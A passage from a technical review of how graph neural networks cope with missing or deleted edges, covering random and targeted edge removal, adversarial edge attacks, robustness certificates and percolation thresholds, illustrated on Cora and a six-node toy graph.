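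On Cora, removing all the edges lowered accuracy by about ten points, so the five-point drop from removing half of them is about half the total effect. The linear decline is also consistent with a graph that has many low-degree nodes. The chance of isolation grows in direct proportion to p for nodes with one neighbour, whereas for nodes with ten it stays near zero until p is large.

However, their no-edge result does not fit the design they describe. A GCN trained without edges is an MLP, and Kipf and Welling, as well as Rao and colleagues, found that using features alone was more than 20 points worse than a GCN on Cora. A smaller gap would make sense if the edges were removed only after training, because W would still reflect what the network had learned from them. Perhaps the code used the damaged graph only in training or only in testing. The 5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of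 how much training on a graph with half its edges missing hurts performance.

A denser graph gives a differently shaped curve. Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, studied gene networks, where the task is to classify a whole graph rather than its nodes. They built an artificial graph from two fully connected clusters of 16 nodes. In every example, the features of one cluster came from a slightly different distribution, and the model had to identify that cluster. They compared a GCN and GATv2, a later version of GAT, with an MLP that ignored the edges. Both GNNs stayed stable until 30% of the edges were gone. GCN fell below the MLP at 70%, whereas GATv2 was still 2.6% ahead at 90%. With no edges, both matched the MLP, as expected when models are trained on the damaged graph.

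Coşkun and colleagues suggest that the GNNs coped because paths within a cluster stayed short, so most nodes could still reach each other within the network's three layers. This is consistent with the path lengths when 30% of edges are deleted, as only about one pair in 40,000 within a cluster is then more than two steps apart. But at 70%, where GCN was already worse than the MLP, about four-fifths of pairs are still within two steps, so short paths can't be the whole explanation. The number of neighbours each node averages over probably matters too. The two feature distributions overlapped by about 90%, so one neighbour provides very little information. Removing 70% of edges leaves a node with an average of 4.5 neighbours out of 15.

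The same study tested two published models on real cancer data, and removing every edge lowered their accuracy by at most 1.4%. This robustness wasn't useful, because a logistic regression trained without the gene network outperformed them in almost every setting. The models apparently made little use of the network even when it was intact.

*A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* tests edge removal on a sparse graph whose edges clearly help classification. The task is to identify illicit Bitcoin transactions among 203,769 transactions joined by 234,355 payment links. Each transaction has 2.3 neighbours on average, so deleting half the links isolates at least a fifth of the transactions. The study deleted links first, then trained GNNs on the remaining graph and passed their output, along with each transaction's own features, to ordinary classifiers.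 The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are illicit with the share of illicit transactions that are flagged.

| Classifier | No graph | Intact graph | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| MLP | 0.866 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.886 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
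| Support vector classifier | 0.648 | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.865 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.888 |

On average, the gain from the GNNs shrank from 0.088 to 0.064 and then to 0.054, so 61% of it remained with half the links removed. This made them the most robust of the seven kinds of graph information in the study. By contrast, embeddings built from random walks along the links went from a gain of 0.062 to a loss of 0.025.

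The support vector classifier inflates the average gain because it was so weak without the GNNs. It accounts for four-fifths of the gain that remains with 50% of edges removed. Across the other four classifiers, the gain fell from 0.043 to 0.014, about a third of its original size. For XGBoost and the random forest, the strongest classifiers without a graph, using the GNN output was worse than using no graph at all once a quarter of the edges had been removed.

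In another Delft bachelor's thesis, *The impact of Graph Neural Network task types on the stability*, Rullens (2024) tested whether node classification is more fragile than other tasks. Rullens removed edges after training, in steps of 10%, with 25 trials per step. With a three-layer GCN, the loss grew roughly linearly for all three tasks. Node classification and link prediction (guessing which nodes are joined) lost about the same amount, and graph classification lost more. With GAT, link prediction lost the most.

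Node classification was generally the most stable task, but each task used a different dataset. Node classification used PubMed, where edges add so little accuracy that any task might look stable. Graph classification used 188 molecules with about 18 atoms each, and deleting a few bonds from a molecule that small changes it a lot. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the data. Repeating the node-classification test on Cora would be an easy first check.

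### Where the results disagree

The studies disagree about whether deleting edges does more harm than adding false ones. Brown found that adding edges did more harm. Coşkun and colleagues found the same at high levels of damage. Ando and Tsugawa found deletion slightly worse for the same number of edges.

Brown's result partly reflects which nodes the changes reach. A random existing edge is likely to touch well-connected nodes, since they have more edges, whereas a random new edge is equally likely to join any two nodes, so it reaches nodes with few neighbours more often. Freezing the network also matters, because a network that trains on false edges can learn to rely on them less. But the timing of training can't explain everything, because Coşkun and colleagues also trained on the damaged graphs. Their false edges all joined opposite clusters, which makes them more misleading than random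 citations, some of which join papers on the same topic.

The strategies in Brown's comparison also change the graph by different amounts. Each strategy was allowed 20 operations, but depending on the strategy, an operation deleted one edge, deleted all of a node's edges, or swapped two edges for two new ones. Deleting 20 edges removes 0.4% of Cora's total, while deleting all the edges of 20 average-degree nodes removes about four times as many. Even deleting 100 edges removes under 2%, far less than in the other studies.

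*Scalable Topology-Preserving Graph Coarsening* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests edge deletion with a method that merges Cora's nodes into a smaller graph, trains a GCN on it and then classifies the nodes of the full graph. Deleting 20% of the edges before merging, instead of 10%, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But the method also deliberately deletes a tenth of the merged graph's edges to make training more stable, and merging discards far more detail than that. The result is therefore little evidence of how a GCN performs when it receives a damaged graph at prediction time.

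Sometimes results vary too much between runs for any comparison. In *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*, a GCN scored 58.9% on the intact CiteSeer graph, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. A five-point loss from removing edges would be very hard to detect against that much variation.

Both Delft theses describe deleting entries from an edge list that stores each edge twice, so they may often have removed only one direction of an edge. This does limited harm in a random test, because each node still loses a share p of its incoming messages and still has a p^d chance of losing all of them. The main difference is that information can no longer travel from a node to its neighbour and back along such an edge. The mistake would matter much more in a test of whether the graph stays connected.

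"Random removal" can also mean picking nodes at random and deleting all the edges attached to them. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) does this with 10% to 70% of the nodes. An edge survives only if neither of its ends is picked, so picking 10% of nodes deletes about 19% of edges, and picking half deletes about 75%. The damage is also more concentrated. In the artificial graph of Coşkun and colleagues, cutting off just two nodes removed at most a quarter of the edges but made GCN perform worse than the MLP, whereas deleting 30% of edges at random did no visible harm.

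That community-detection study also discards any network that becomes disconnected and generates a new one. Its task, finding groups of densely linked nodes, requires a connected network, but the same rule would bias a test of node classification. On a graph as sparse as Cora, almost every draw at p = 0.5 disconnects some nodes, and accuracy is most likely to fall on those nodes. Keeping only the connected draws would exclude much of the accuracy loss that the test is meant to measure.

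## Removing edges chosen as critical

A test on critical edges ranks the edges and removes the highest-ranked first, whereas random removal uses no ranking. The ranking rule therefore determines what the test measures, and the same edge can rank first under one rule and last under another. Some rules use only the graph, while others need a trained model.

### The selection rules

| Rule | An edge is critical if | Work to rank Cora's edges once | Re-rank after each removal? |
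|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | its removal splits a connected part of the graph | about 8,000 steps | no need |
| Edge betweenness | many shortest paths use it | about 14 million steps | yes |
| Degree product | it joins two well-connected nodes | about 8,000 steps | yes, at little cost |
| Edges of central nodes | one of its ends is a hub or lies on many shortest paths | 8,000 or 14 million steps | optional |
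| Explanation score | it contributed to the model's prediction | up to 5,278 runs of the model | yes |
| Loss increase | deleting it raises the model's loss the most | one backward pass, or 5,278 runs for exact values | yes |

The step counts give only the rough size of the job.

A single search through the graph finds every bridge, meaning every edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph. An edge either is a bridge or isn't, so the tester has to rank the bridges by something else, such as the size of the smaller piece each one cuts off. Many bridges lead to a node with only one neighbour, and deleting one of these isolates only that node. Deleting a bridge never turns another edge into a bridge, so the list stays valid, but it may run out before the test has removed the planned share of edges.

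Edge betweenness measures how much of the graph's traffic would pass along an edge if everything took the shortest route. Holme, Kim and colleagues, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, define it as

C_B(e) = Σ_{s≠t} σ_st(e) / σ_st

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths between nodes s and t, and σ_st(e) is the number of those that include edge e. For each pair of nodes, an edge scores 1 if it lies on their only shortest path, and 1/2 if it lies on only one of two shortest paths.

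Removing an edge reroutes the shortest paths that used it, which changes the betweenness scores of other edges. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives the example of two communities joined by two edges, where most shortest paths happen to use only one, so that edge scores high and the other scores low. Once the high-scoring edge is removed, all paths between the communities use the other edge, but a ranking computed at the start would still place it low. Removing the highest-scoring edge, recalculating the scores and repeating avoids this problem.

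Recalculating edge betweenness after every removal is slow on large graphs. According to *Community structure in social and biological networks*, one calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges. Removing a tenth of Cora's edges this way takes about 7.5 billion steps, which is manageable, but removing a tenth of PubMed's takes nearly 4 trillion. Recalculating after every 1% of edges is a reasonable compromise.

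Scoring edges by the degrees of their two ends takes less computation than calculating betweenness. Holme and colleagues tried the product, sum, minimum and maximum of the two degrees, and chose the product because it tracked betweenness best. Deleting edges by betweenness still did more damage than deleting them by degree on a coauthorship network of physicists and a map of internet connections. *Network higher-order structure dismantling* (Peng, Fan and Lü, 2024) uses another local score, bridgeness, which is high when an edge joins two large clusters without belonging to a large cluster itself.

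Some tests rank nodes and delete every edge of the chosen ones. This makes the damage hard to compare with that from an edge-by-edge test. The best-connected node in Cora has 168 neighbours, so choosing it deletes 3% of all edges.

Other rules use a model to choose the edges. An explanation method scores each edge by how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest version deletes one edge at a time, reruns the model and records the change. *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (2023) uses explanation methods to choose edges for an attack. A high score doesn't mean the edge was helpful, because the prediction it supported may have been wrong.

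The worst case for a budget of b edges is the set R that solves

max over R ⊆ E with |R| ≤ b of loss(f_θ(A_R, X), y)

Here E is the list of edges and A_R is the adjacency matrix without the edges in R. Trying every set of edges is impractical for all but the smallest budgets, since Cora has almost 14 million pairs of edges. A greedy search deletes the most damaging edge, re-ranks the rest and repeats. A faster method takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each edge's weight and deletes the edge whose derivative is most negative. That estimate assumes a small change in weight, but deletion changes it from 1 to 0. Neither method is certain to find the worst set, so the damage found is a lower bound on the worst case.

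### The same rules on the six-node graph

In the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, node 3's one-step GCN output was 0.577, and any positive value puts the node in the correct class. Deleting a single edge gives only five distinct cases. The betweenness values in the table count each pair of nodes once. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles every value but doesn't change their order.

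| Edge removed | Betweenness | Degree product | Node 3's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 (the bridge) | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 1–3 or 2–3 | 4 | 6 | 0.378 |
| 4–5 or 4–6 | 4 | 6 | 0.539 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 4 | 0.707 |
| 5–6 | 1 | 4 | 0.577 |

All nine shortest paths between the triangles use the bridge, so every rule that looks only at the graph deletes it first. This helps the classifier, because all six nodes then end up at +1 or −1 with the correct sign. No node now has a neighbour from the other class, so no further deletion can cause an error. A tester who followed edge betweenness to the end would see perfect accuracy throughout and might conclude that the model is very robust.

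A rule that ranks edges by how much loss their removal causes on node 3 starts with edge 1–3 or 2–3 and puts the bridge last. The derivative gives the same order but underestimates the changes. It predicts that deleting edge 1–3 will lower node 3's output by 0.137, when the actual drop is 0.199, and that deleting the bridge will raise it by 0.322, when the actual rise is 0.423.

An edge that is critical to connectivity can harm the classifier. On a graph with high homophily, nodes of one class tend to form clusters, so edges between clusters are the most likely to join different classes. Before running any model, one can check how often this happens by computing the share of same-class edges among those the removal rule selects. On Cora that share is 0.81 for random removal. If a rule's first 528 edges all joined different classes, deleting them would raise the homophily of the remaining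 graph to 0.90. Any fall in accuracy would then have to come from nodes that lost too many neighbours, and would understate the value of the remaining edges.

Some methods delete top-ranked edges to improve a model. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) ranks edges by how sensitive they make a GCN to noise and attacks, then removes the highest-scoring ones. Cutting 20% of CiteSeer's edges this way lowered accuracy on the unattacked graph from 68.4% to 66.2%, so the removed edges were still of some use.

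### Deleting the edges of central nodes

*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, by Goel and colleagues, compares random with targeted deletion on synthetic graphs. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, with 25 neighbours per node on average and at most 100 nodes per community. The mixing parameter, which is the share of edges that lead to other communities, ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Each node has 32 numerical features drawn around its community's centre.

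Goel and colleagues trained GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on the community labels, which makes their task close to node classification, while DiffPool, MinCut and DMoN group nodes without labels. They ran each setting 50 times.

Both kinds of deletion remove the edges of up to 70% of the nodes. Random deletion chooses each node with equal probability. Targeted deletion ranks nodes by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that pass through them, and chooses each with probability proportional to its rank.

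| Model | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | steady until 30–50%, then a collapse | 0.88 to 0.18 |
| GAT | falls by 76–83% | falls by 81–85% |
| GraphSAGE | falls by 70–79% | falls by 73–80% |
| MinCut | 0.54 to 0.21 | 0.52 to 0.20 |
| DiffPool | 0.50 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.34 |
| DMoN | 0.82 to 0.44 | 0.80 to 0.43 |

The GAT and GraphSAGE ranges cover all five mixing levels, and the other scores are for the clearest communities. Targeting made little difference to any model. One reason is that the targeting was mild, since drawing nodes with probability proportional to rank makes the most central node only about twice as likely as the median node to be drawn next. Targeting also can't add much when the damage is heavy, because removing every edge from a random 70% of nodes already deletes 91% of the edges.

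The scores measure element-centric similarity, which compares two ways of dividing nodes into groups. When groups don't overlap, its formula reduces to something simple. A node's score is the number of nodes shared by its true group and its predicted group, divided by the size of the larger one. The overall score is the average over nodes. With ten equal communities and errors spread evenly, an accuracy of a gives

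similarity = a² + (1 − a)² / 9

A similarity of 0.88 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, and 0.18 to about 37%. GCN's 80% fall in similarity would be a fall of about 60% in accuracy. That is still severe, but this study's percentages aren't directly comparable with those from studies that measure accuracy.

A missing self-loop could explain much of the fall. The paper's GCN formula uses A where Kipf and Welling's uses A + I, so a node without edges would receive nothing, not even its own features, and all such nodes would get the same default label. If this happened to 70% of the nodes in ten communities of 100, and the GCN labelled the rest correctly, the similarity would be about 0.16, slightly below the reported 0.18. Common code libraries add self-loops by default, so the experiments may not have followed the printed formula. Anyone repeating the test should check whether the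 code added self-loops before interpreting the fall.

Results on Cora raise the same suspicion. Under the heaviest targeted deletion, GCN fell from 0.81 to 0.24, GAT from 0.79 to 0.15 and GraphSAGE from 0.80 to 0.28. Giving every paper the same topic would score about 0.18. A network that used only the words should score higher than all three, since 55% accuracy corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.34. It is not obvious why GNNs that still received each paper's words as input would score lower than that.

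Goel and colleagues discarded disconnected networks, but removing all of a node's edges always disconnects it, so they can only have checked the rest of the network. The procedure they cite, from *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (Wei, Moriano and Kannan, 2024), works this way. Wei and colleagues delete the chosen nodes along with their edges and compare communities among the remaining nodes. On 1,000-node networks with very clear communities, they found it difficult to keep the remainder connected when targeted removal reached 35% of nodes, so they used lower levels there. A node classification test would still score the stripped nodes, so at 70% deletion most of the score would come from nodes with no neighbours, and it would be a poor measure of which edges were critical.

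### Seven ways to thin a citation network

In *Learning on Incomplete Graphs*, Hassan and Arifuzzaman compared seven rules for removing edges, each at eleven settings, on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. They ran each of the 693 configurations five times. They removed the edges before training the models, and they report accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the full graph.

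| Rule | Average over all settings | With at least 70% of edges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each node's k most similar neighbours | 94.6 | 83.3 |
| Keep the graph's spectral properties | 91.5 | 82.2 |
| Remove edges at random | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| Remove edges below a similarity threshold | 89.8 | 81.2 |
| Keep each node's best-connected neighbours | 87.6 | 82.5 |
| Remove edges of hubs | 84.1 | 81.5 |
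| Keep only the k-core | 82.7 | 76.5 |

Similarity here means how alike two papers' words are. The k-core is the largest part of the graph in which every node has at least k neighbours within that part.

Random removal beat hub removal by more than six points on average, but the settings removed different numbers of edges, so this gap alone is not strong evidence that hub edges matter. In the rules that use a parameter k, it ranges from 1 to 10. Papers in these citation networks average between three and five neighbours, so at k = 10 the similarity rule keeps all the neighbours of most papers, while the k-core contains at most a small part of the graph. The averages therefore reflect both how well a rule chooses edges and how many it deletes.

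The right-hand column is a fairer comparison, although its settings still vary between 70% and 100% removal. In that column, six of the seven rules fall within about two points of one another, and hub removal is only half a point worse than random removal. The rules could not lower accuracy much further, because in Kipf and Welling's results a network that uses only words keeps about 75% of a GCN's accuracy, averaged over the three datasets. The k-core rule's 76.5% is close to that, which would be expected if most of its heavy settings left almost no edges. The other six rules kept roughly a quarter to a third of the edges' benefit.

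The rule of keeping similar neighbours probably works because papers with similar words tend to share a topic, so it deletes many misleading edges. Hassan and Arifuzzaman noticed that the rule sometimes raised accuracy when it removed only a few edges.

### Larger changes to the graph and larger losses

Some evidence on critical edges comes from graph classification rather than node classification. Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed up to 20 edges, or 12%, in graphs of three communities with ten nodes each. A one-layer network classified each graph into one of two classes. Changing edges within communities hardly affected accuracy, while changing edges between communities lowered it quickly.

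The result comes from how the graphs were labeled. Testa and colleagues assigned each graph's class by counting the edges between its communities and comparing the count with the median. They gave all nodes the same features, so a network could use only the edges to predict the class. Changing an edge between communities changed the count that defined the class, and a network whose prediction changed accordingly would be marked wrong against the old label. In node classification where communities match the classes, edges between communities carry misleading messages, so deleting them should help.

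The study's theory also predicts that edges between clusters affect a network's outputs the most. As predicted, deleting the bridge in the toy graph changed node 3's output more than any other deletion did, but it moved the output towards the correct answer.

Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, deleted 10% of Cora's edges under four rules and used the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, to measure how much the adjacency matrix changed.

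| Rule for deleting 10% of Cora's edges | Operator norm of the change |
|---|---|
| Within dense cores | 9.20 |
| Highest edge betweenness | 7.50 |
| Random | 4.23 |
| PR-BCD, an attack that aims to raise the loss | 3.77 |

Concentrated damage gives a larger norm than scattered damage. Deleting k edges from one node gives a norm of √k, while deleting k edges that share no nodes gives 1. When Gany and colleagues deleted half of Cora's edges by betweenness, the norm was 12.92, almost exactly the √168 = 12.96 that results from stripping the best-connected paper of all its neighbours. Betweenness apparently goes after hubs. The attack has no reason to, because a hub can lose many neighbours without changing class. (Their core rule deletes edges inside the densest parts of the graph, whereas Hassan and Arifuzzaman's keeps those edges and deletes the rest, so the two studies test opposite things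 under the name "k-core".)

### Why attacks mostly add edges

An attacker who can add or delete edges mostly adds them. On each of the three citation networks in *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020), at least 83.4% of Nettack's edge changes were additions, and at least 98.5% of the added edges joined papers of different classes. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the strongest attacks on every model they tested, including defended models, also mostly added edges.

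An attacker can choose from far more edges to add than to delete. Cora has 5,278 edges but about 3.66 million pairs of papers without an edge, almost 700 for each existing edge. A typical paper has four neighbours and could be linked to about 2,700 others. Many of Nettack's targets had only one neighbour: 21.5% of them on Cora, 42.5% on PubMed and 50% on CiteSeer. An attacker limited to such a target's own edges can make only one deletion.

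The attacker can also choose a new neighbour by its features and degree. In a GCN, a neighbour with few other edges counts for more. *Structack* (2021) added 5% more edges between nodes of different degrees and then trained a GCN. Accuracy fell further when the new edges joined nodes with few neighbours, and when they joined nodes far apart in the graph, since distant papers in a citation graph are less likely to share a topic.

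In the toy graph, adding an edge between nodes 3 and 5 lowers node 3's output from 0.577 to 0.269, a larger fall than any single deletion causes. Similarly, *GUARD* (2022) cites an earlier study that tried every possible one-edge change and found that insertions succeeded much more often than deletions.

*GUARD* adds that deletion has a natural limit, because a GCN that loses all of a node's edges is at worst an MLP. This limit applies when every edge is deleted, but an attacker can do more damage by deleting only some of the edges. Suppose a node has a correct feature of +1, three neighbours with +1 and two with −1, all weighted equally. The sum, including the node's own feature, is +2. Deleting the three helpful neighbours makes it −1, which is wrong, but deleting all five leaves +1, which is right. In a worst-case deletion test, accuracy can therefore fall below the no-edge control and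 rise again as the last edges are removed.

The damage from deleting everything also depends on the model. On the citation networks, Rao and colleagues found that a GCN lost 5% to 14% of its accuracy after full deletion, while a GIN, which adds up the features of each node's neighbours, lost 31% to 50%.

An attack's success rate is thus weak evidence about the effect of missing edges unless the attacker could only delete edges. Most attack code can enforce that restriction by searching only existing edges, as Gany and colleagues did for PR-BCD.

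### Certificates for deletions

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is robust, because the attack may have missed a change that would alter it. A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a node's predicted class. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes an exact search for trained models. The search marks every edge that the attacker could change as unknown, then tries to fill in the unknowns so that the prediction changes. If no way of filling them in changes the prediction, the prediction is certified.

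The search processes the unknown edges nearest the target first and skips any in a disconnected part of the graph. Limiting deletions per node shortens the search further. For example, if a node has five deletable edges and a limit of two, the other three must stay once the search has deleted two.

Most budgets allow both additions and deletions. A certificate for such a budget also covers deletions alone, since they are among the allowed changes. But a node that fails the combined test may have failed only because of an added edge, so the share of certified nodes understates how well a model withstands missing edges. Measuring that requires a separate certificate that allows only deletions.

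Node 3 in the toy graph shows how different the two answers can be. No set of deletions can make its output negative. If node 3 keeps at least one neighbour in its triangle, the positive terms always outweigh node 4's negative term. If it loses both but keeps the bridge, its own feature contributes 1/2, and node 4 subtracts at most 1/2 because the bridge and its self-loop give it a degree of at least 2. The lowest possible output is exactly 0, which requires deleting edges 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 and 4–6, so the node is certified against any three deletions. If the attacker can also add edges, three changes are enough to misclassify it. Adding 3–5 and 3–6 and deleting 1–3 gives an output of −0.213.

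Deletion certificates also take much less computation than certificates against added edges. Suppose a node in a two-layer GCN has four neighbours, and every node around it also has four, with no overlaps. Its prediction depends on 52 edges, 16 within two steps and 36 just beyond them that affect node degrees. There are 23,478 ways to delete up to three of these edges, few enough to try them all. In Cora, there are about 3.3 billion ways to give the same node three new neighbours, before counting any edges added elsewhere. A tester can therefore certify many ordinary papers against a few deletions without special software, by running the frozen model on every possible graph. Predictions for papers near a hub depend on far more edges, so the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check.

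## Breaking the graph into disconnected parts

Deleting edges leaves nodes with fewer neighbours to average over. It can also fragment the graph, breaking it into parts with no path between them. Cutting a fully connected cluster of 16 nodes down to a ring removes 87% of its 120 edges without disconnecting anything. But if two triangles are joined by a single edge, deleting that one edge out of seven splits the graph in half. A tester can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone which kind of damage caused it, so they have to measure the graph as well as the model.

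### Measuring the damage to the graph

*The structure and function of complex networks* suggests that the simplest indicator of a network's resilience may be the share of nodes in its largest connected component. Two other useful measures are the number of isolated nodes and the share of each test node's receptive field that survives edge deletion, averaged over the test nodes. For a graph neural network with L layers, that share is the fraction of the other nodes within L steps of the test node in the intact graph that are still within L steps after the deletion.

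On the six-node graph, with a two-layer network, the measurements come out as follows.

| Edges removed | Largest component | Isolated nodes | Average receptive field kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1–3 | 100% | 0 | 91% |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 83% | 1 | 71% |
| 3–4 (the bridge) | 50% | 0 | 58% |

Deleting an edge can remove a node from another node's receptive field even if the graph stays connected. For example, deleting edge 1–3 removes node 4 from node 1's receptive field, because the remaining path through node 2 is three steps long.

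The size of the largest component after edge removal needs to be compared with its size in the original graph, because Cora starts out in several pieces. Of its 5,278 edges, 209 lie outside the largest component.

A control run can separate the effect of splitting the graph from the effect of losing edges. A spanning tree connects all the nodes of a connected graph with the fewest possible edges, one fewer than the number of nodes. Keeping a spanning tree in each connected part of Cora takes at most 2,707 edges, so a tester can delete nearly half the edges without splitting any part. If randomly deleting the same number of edges lowers accuracy much more, the extra loss probably comes from nodes that were cut off, though individual nodes also keep different numbers of neighbours in the two runs.

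### The percolation threshold

Percolation theory describes the connected clusters that remain after random deletion. In a large random graph, the largest component holds a nonvanishing fraction of the nodes until deletion reaches a threshold, beyond which only small pieces remain. Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this threshold from the node degrees alone in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*.

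The idea is to follow an edge and see how many new edges lead on from the node at its end. Well-connected nodes have more edges leading to them, so the node at the end of a random edge has an average degree of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. One of those edges is the one just followed, which leaves ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 others. If each edge survives with probability q, an average of q(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1) edges lead on. Above 1, each step reaches more nodes than the last, so the cluster can grow to a fixed share of the graph. Below 1, it dies out. The kept fraction at collapse is therefore

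q_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Cohen and colleagues studied deleted nodes. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues found the same threshold for deleted edges. When a test deletes both, the fraction of nodes kept times the fraction of edges kept has to stay above q_c.

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of nodes is equally likely to share an edge. The mean squared degree is ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩, so the formula reduces to q_c = 1/⟨k⟩. *Network resilience* (2020) gives the same result as the fraction removed, 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. With a mean degree of 4, close to that of the citation networks, q_c is 1/4, so the large component survives until about 75% of the edges are removed.

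The other two measurements can also be calculated for such a graph. The largest component's share of the nodes, S, satisfies S = 1 − e^(−4qS), and the share of isolated nodes is e^(−4q). A node has on average 4 nodes one step away and 16 two steps away. Deletion keeps a share q of the first group and q² of the second, so the expected two-step receptive field falls to (4q + 16q²)/20 of its original size.

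| Edges removed | Largest component | Isolated nodes | Two-step receptive field kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 97% | 3% | 83% |
| 30% | 92% | 6% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% | 14% | 30% |
| 70% | 31% | 30% | 13% |
| 75% | near 0% | 37% | 10% |

When half the edges are removed, four-fifths of the nodes are still connected to one another, but the receptive field of a two-layer GNN has lost 70% of its nodes. The receptive field shrinks smoothly through the 75% threshold, so there is no reason to expect a shallow network's accuracy to drop suddenly there. A tester who sees a sudden drop should look for another cause, such as a bug in how the code handles isolated nodes.

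### Hubs and targeted removal

Real graphs often have a heavy-tailed degree distribution, in which most nodes have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Hubs raise ⟨k²⟩ much more than ⟨k⟩, which lowers q_c, so the large component survives more deletion.

Cora's best-connected paper has 168 neighbours and adds 168²/2,708, or 10.4, to the mean squared degree. The other papers together add at least 14.7. The threshold q_c is therefore at most 0.18, so by the formula the largest component collapses only after at least 82% of edges are removed, compared with 74% for an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree. Measuring the largest component directly takes seconds and is more reliable than this rough estimate, because the derivation assumes a large graph with random links and ignores loops, whereas citation networks contain many triangles.

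Cohen and colleagues studied networks in which the number of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−α). When α is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold approaches 100% removal. For the physical internet, with α of about 2.5, they concluded that more than 99% of the nodes would have to fail before the network broke apart. This result depends on how far the tail of the degree distribution extends. Callaway and colleagues used the same exponent but cut off the distribution at degrees around 100, and found a threshold of q_c = 0.17, or 83% removal.

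A large component may survive but still exclude most nodes. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* examines power-law networks in which many nodes have a single neighbour. When half of the nodes fail in a network resembling the internet, only about 25% of the survivors remain in the large component. Hubs hold it together while nodes with few neighbours drop off, and random edge removal also isolates those nodes first. Because every test node counts equally in node classification, the survival of a large component is only weak reassurance about performance on that task.

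Hubs help a network survive random removal but make it vulnerable to targeted removal. Callaway and colleagues deleted the best-connected nodes of a power-law network with an exponent of 2.7, and the large component vanished after about 1% of the nodes were gone. The deleted nodes, all those with more than 10 neighbours, hold about 13% of the edge ends, so with random links their removal deletes about a quarter of the edges. The damage is therefore much larger when measured in edges than in nodes. Targeting still makes a large difference, because random deletion of a quarter of the edges would leave the same network's large component in place. Betweenness-targeted deletion also tends to strip hubs, so it can fragment a graph well before random deletion would.

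Bridges become more common as deletion proceeds. In *The Fate of Articulation Points and Bredges in Percolation*, Bonneau, Tishby and colleagues (2021) calculated the probability that each edge is a bridge (a "bredge" in their spelling) after random deletion. An edge on a cycle is not a bridge at first, because the rest of the cycle provides another route, but it can become one once the cycle breaks. In the six-node graph, deleting edge 1–2 turns both 1–3 and 2–3 into bridges. A list of the intact graph's bridges therefore misses many of the edges whose loss would split the graph after some edges have been deleted.

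### Distant breaks and shallow networks

Breaking the graph apart can affect a GNN's prediction for a node only if the break is close to that node. In a GCN with L layers and frozen parameters, deleting an edge can change a node's output only if at least one end of the edge lies within L steps of the node. If the nearer end is exactly L steps away, the deletion changes only the normalization coefficients.

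Suppose a single bridge joins two groups of 1,000 nodes, each node has four neighbours, and there are no short loops near the bridge. Deleting the bridge halves the largest component, but in a two-layer GCN only the two ends of the bridge and their six other neighbours lose part of their receptive field. Another 18 nodes have slightly different coefficients. The remaining 1,974 outputs are unchanged, so accuracy can hardly change.

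High accuracy after such a split therefore reflects the network's depth, not robustness to missing information, because the model never used the information the split removed. The same split could affect a deeper GNN, or a method that spreads known labels along long paths, quite differently.

### Cutting 49 datasets into pieces

Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, tested how much performance on standard datasets depends on their edges. They trained a five-layer GCN on each dataset and on altered versions of it, and expressed each score as a percentage of the score on the original. Six alterations changed the node features. The seven edge alterations were deleting every edge, joining every pair of nodes, rewiring half of the edges while keeping each node's degree, cutting the graph into neighbourhoods of three different sizes, and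 cutting it between dense groups.

The neighbourhood cut, called k-hop fragmentation, works as follows.

1. Pick a random seed node.
2. Group it with all the nodes within k steps.
3. Delete every edge between this fragment and the rest of the graph.
4. Pick another seed among the remaining nodes, and repeat until every node belongs to a fragment.

On the six-node graph with k = 1, starting from node 1 makes the left triangle a fragment and deletes only the bridge. Starting from node 3 also puts node 4 in the fragment, which keeps the bridge but deletes edges 4–5 and 4–6. A cut meant to remove long-range paths can therefore also separate some nodes from their immediate neighbours.

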